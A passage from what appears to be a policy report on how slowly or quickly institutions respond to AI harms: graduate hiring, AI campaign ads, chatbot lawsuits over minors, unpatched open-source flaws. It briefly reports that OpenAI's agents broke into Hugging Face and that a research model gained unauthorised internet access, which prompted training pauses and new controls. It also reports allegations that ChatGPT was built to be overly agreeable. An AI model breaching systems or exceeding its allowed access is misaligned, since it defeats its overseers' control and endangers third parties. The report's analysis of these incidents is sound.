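The most exposed occupations employ many graduates. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might hire fewer of them even without AI, and the smaller estimates would be closer to the truth. But AI may be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education would remove part of the effect the economists want to measure. These data can't show which explanation is right.

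National surveys also show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in the government's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial firms, where both exceed 20 points, but differ for education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers may explain some of the difference.

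Other research supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and total employment. It also describes a British study that found slower hiring at firms highly exposed to AI, particularly for junior positions. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites data from the job site Indeed, where US entry-level postings fell 7.5% in the year to May 2026. People with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs, so new graduates also face tougher competition.

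Entry-level hiring has therefore very probably weakened in office jobs exposed to AI, but it is less certain that AI is the main cause. A charity can help these graduates without settling the cause, but a legislator who wants AI companies to pay for the help needs to establish it.

Most public money for retraining goes through programs that predate the problem and were designed for other people. Congress gave states about $2.9 billion in fiscal year 2024 under the main federal job-training law. The largest part, about $1.1 billion, was for "dislocated workers", who have generally lost a job. A graduate who has never had a job may qualify for the rest, but so do many other people, and he cannot collect unemployment insurance.

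Companies have mostly offered training in AI itself. In July 2025 Microsoft promised more than $4 billion in cash and technology over five years to schools, colleges and nonprofits that teach AI skills. The technology includes Microsoft's own products, which may also win it future customers. The training could help graduates apply for the 35% of entry-level jobs that, according to *The Capability Transfer*, ask for AI skills. It would do little for graduates who already have those skills and still can't find a job.

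Retraining also has a mixed record. A large randomized trial of earlier federal programs by Mathematica, a research firm, found that career counseling raised people's earnings, while money for training produced no clear gain within 30 months. Spending more on the same courses might therefore achieve little.

Governments could also pay employers to hire beginners, but each added job can cost more than the subsidy per hire. Suppose a government offers $10,000 for each new graduate hired, and employers claim it for 100,000 people, at a total cost of $1 billion. If employers would have hired 70,000 of them anyway, the subsidy creates 30,000 jobs at about $33,000 each. That could still be worth paying if a first job raises someone's earnings for decades, but a government would need a trial to find out.

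Better data would cost less, but a register of AI-related layoffs would miss most of this harm unless companies also had to report the jobs they left unfilled. Even then, companies might not know, or admit, that AI was the reason.

### AI-generated campaign ads

In the 2026 midterms, AI made it cheap to show a candidate saying or doing something that never happened. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the total was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in 2024. That implies only about $60,000 in 2024, so the multiple mainly reflects that almost nobody was using such ads then, or almost nobody was counting them. The $187 million covers ads about any subject and is separate from the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

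Much of the spending on AI-generated political ads came late in the campaign. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), a count by academics who track political advertising, found at least 164 such ads and $80 million of spending by early September. By mid-October the project had found 220 ads and at least $137 million of spending, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). If the totals are comparable, campaigns spent about $57 million between the two counts, when opponents had little time to correct a false impression.

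Not all these ads were deceptive. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, describes uses ranging from replacing stock footage to inventing a monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. A computer-generated wheat field doesn't mislead viewers about anything important. Other ads showed opponents beside people they may never have met. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans used AI to place opponents alongside figures such as Hillary Clinton. Republican-affiliated groups produced about 90% of the ads in Deck's final count.

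According to Rogelberg, more than 70% of the videos carried no disclosure that they contained AI. The true share may be higher, because researchers can easily find labeled videos but may never notice unlabeled ones that look real. The 70% doesn't measure deception, though, since voters don't need a warning about some AI content, such as an artificial wheat field.

Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the lack of disclosure on a patchwork of state laws. Texas and California passed the first laws against deceptive election videos in 2019, and many states followed. These laws differ in which ads they cover, how close to an election they apply, and whether a label is enough. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's newer laws, one of them on free speech grounds.

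Federal law offers less protection. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule for AI in campaign ads. It said an existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting a candidate applied regardless of the technology used. That ban is narrow, and an ad that names its sponsor can show an invented scene without pretending to come from the opponent.

Nobody has shown how many votes these ads changed, if any. Democrats won control of Congress even though Republicans made most of the ads, which counts against a very large effect, but Republicans might have done worse without them. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that ordinary campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Few of those experiments tested television ads, and none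 tested realistic AI videos.

A small effect could still matter in a close Senate race. An ad that reached a million voters and shifted the result among them by 0.2 percentage points would move 2,000 votes. To detect an effect that small reliably, researchers would need to show the ad to about a million people and compare them with a million others. Most experiments are far smaller, so a finding of "no effect" would not rule out an effect of this size.

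The ads could also do harm without changing any votes. People who have seen several convincing fakes may stop believing a real recording of a politician taking a bribe. Labels might help, but if most AI videos carry none, voters who learn to look for labels may trust unlabeled videos too much. Some fairly basic measures are still missing: a national disclosure rule that distinguishes invented events from harmless illustration, a public archive of the ads, and tests of whether labels help.

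### Chatbots and minors

The evidence about chatbots and minors began with individual deaths. Families then went to court, and companies and governments acted in the following months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | A 14-year-old in Florida dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters |
| October 2024 | His mother sues, and Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
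| August 2025 | The parents of a 16-year-old in California sue OpenAI over his death |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to explain how they protect minors who use chatbots as companions, and OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots, and Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
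| June 2026 | Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger restrictions and parental controls |
| October 14, 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI |

A lawsuit is an accusation, and none of these cases proves that a chatbot caused a death. A young person in distress may turn to a chatbot because he is already in danger, and a good response might help him. But a product with hundreds of millions of users can do a lot of harm even if it seldom fails. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At 800 million users, that was 1.2 million people a week. If ChatGPT responded badly to only 1% of them (a hypothetical rate), that would be 12,000 people a week.

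The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), their main allegation is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. The states also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to hurt themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to the product.

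These cases are easier to win in one respect because they are about consumer protection. A parent who sues over a death has to persuade a court that the chatbot helped cause it. A state can instead argue that OpenAI told people its product was safe while failing to disclose risks it knew about. Meta had already agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety after facing similar arguments, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

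OpenAI replied that it has built protections for different ages, including parental controls and break reminders, and that it will keep working with experts and states. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. It notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The smaller coalition may mean that other states doubt the case or are waiting to see how it goes.

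The FTC has also widened its scrutiny beyond companion chatbots and minors, the focus of its 2025 orders. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency can punish a company for misleading the public about its safeguards, but an inquiry doesn't mean that it has found a violation.

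Very little of this response depended on philanthropy. Families and their lawyers bore the early costs, companies paid for changes to their products, and taxpayers are paying for the states' suits. A donor who had looked only at grants for children's safety would have underestimated how much effort would soon go into addressing this harm.

Evidence that the changes work is missing. California's law requires companion chatbots to have a plan for responding to talk of suicide and to remind minors to take breaks. It also lets injured users sue. Reminders cost little, which makes them attractive to companies and legislators, but a lonely teenager can dismiss one with a tap. OpenAI could test its reminders by showing them to a random half of the teenagers whose parents agree, then comparing how long each group uses ChatGPT and how they feel some months later. An outside researcher would need the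 company's help to run that test.

### Software flaws and OpenAI's agents

AI has made it much easier to find software flaws that attackers could exploit, but it has not sped up repairs as much. This gap matters most for open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Banks and hospitals rely on it, but its maintainers often have other jobs.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give organizations its strongest models for finding and repairing software flaws. Anthropic itself also reports flaws in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's count in May, and Anthropic (2026) published a newer one in November.

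| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled in less than six months. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, while maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the existing reports, even if no new ones arrived.

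VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, drew a harsher count from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Only 217 entries were marked fixed, and another 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number marked fixed had risen by just 15 since September.

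KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site that also searches for flaws, explains why 217 and 629 can both be right. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a repair, even if they never replied to Anthropic, while the 217 depends on the ledger's status labels. The 629 is therefore the better measure of repairs, but it is only 12% of the reports. Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products.

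Some of the reports in the backlog are false. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has judged 25 of the reports he received and found that 19 were not security flaws and the other six were minor. One project can't show whether the rest of the unchecked reports are equally poor. If they were, the true backlog would be closer to 2,000 than 4,458, though somebody would still have to read the false reports to rule them out.

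VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. This suggests the damage so far is small, but it is weaker evidence about the thousands of flaws that remain secret, since an attacker with a similar model could find the same ones.

Most of the people who check reports and write fixes are unpaid volunteers, according to *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security. In May 2026, Alpha-Omega began paying engineers to work alongside maintainers of important software, including the Linux kernel and the Rust and PHP programming languages. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* describes their job as checking findings, helping write fixes and handling surges of reports.

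In June, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, OpenAI and others joined Akrites, an effort to coordinate repairs. Akrites' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, warns that AI is outpacing maintainers' ability to patch flaws. A separate coalition, Athena, had already turned more than 20,000 findings into over 2,000 patches, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

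These companies have a strong reason to help because their own products contain the software. But repairs to open-source software are a public good, so the companies may still contribute too little. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep while AI coding tools give them more to review.

Careful checking appears to help a great deal. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. KIberblick says maintainers have repaired 80% of the 120 flaws that its service checked and reported. That record is small and self-reported, but 80% is far better than 12%. A donor who wants safer software should probably pay for people to check and repair flaws before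 paying for another search.

In OpenAI's case, its own systems caused the trouble. In August, about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. After a research model later gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

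OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The company now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a written, evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and a review before the model moves from research to use by staff or the public.

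OpenAI accepted delays and extra work to do all this, though no new federal law required it to. Outsiders have since applied some pressure. The states' suits against OpenAI also accuse it of creating "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Xinhua reports that some of the states want to restrict self-improving models unless developers can show the models are aligned with human values. But OpenAI still decides whether its own safety argument is good enough. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence and the power to delay a release would be a stronger check.

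### When action comes sooner

Action might come sooner when people can identify the victims, someone can sue a company, or the harm is sudden. The table splits the security case into OpenAI's agents and the repair backlog because they differ on all three.

| Harm | Identifiable victims | A company to sue | Sudden | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Rarely | No | No | Mostly older programs, 16 months after the first payroll study |
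| AI campaign ads | Candidates, but seldom voters | Seldom | Yes | State laws since 2019, but no specific federal disclosure rule |
| Chatbots and minors | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Product changes 8 months after the Florida death, and a California law after 20 |
| Unrepaired software flaws | Not before an attack | Seldom | No, though reports surged | Industry coalitions within three months of Glasswing's launch |
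| Break-ins by OpenAI's agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | A pause in some training about a month after the July breach |

The two harms with identifiable victims and a company to sue led the companies responsible to make changes. The harm with none of the three features has had the weakest response. The economic theory of liability would predict this pattern, but the features tend to appear together, so these cases can't show which one matters most.

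The software backlog is an exception. Companies organized quickly even though nobody had sued them and few attacks had occurred. They expected to be among the victims and, unlike unemployed graduates, had the money and engineers to respond. This suggests that a harm may get quick attention if it threatens a powerful group, whether or not that group can sue.

Campaign ads are an exception for a similar reason. Legislators passed laws years before AI ads became common, perhaps because politicians can easily imagine themselves appearing in a fake video. Yet most of the videos in 2026 carried no disclosure. An early law can still leave people poorly protected if it covers only some states or if officials seldom enforce it.

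The cost of the remedy could explain much of the pattern too. A company can add parental controls in a few months, but supporting every graduate who can't find a job would cost billions of dollars a year. People also agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a child to hurt himself, while economists still disagree about how far AI has reduced hiring.

These four cases can illustrate the pattern but not establish it, because they are well known, and a harm often becomes well known because somebody has sued or a government has acted. To test the pattern, researchers could draw a random sample from the AI Incident Database and record whether each harm was sudden, had identifiable victims and involved a company that someone could sue. Other researchers, who hadn't seen those answers, could then measure how long it took for a company to change its product or a government to act. They would also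 need to add gradual harms from employment and health statistics, because nobody files an incident report about events such as a firm deciding not to advertise a job.
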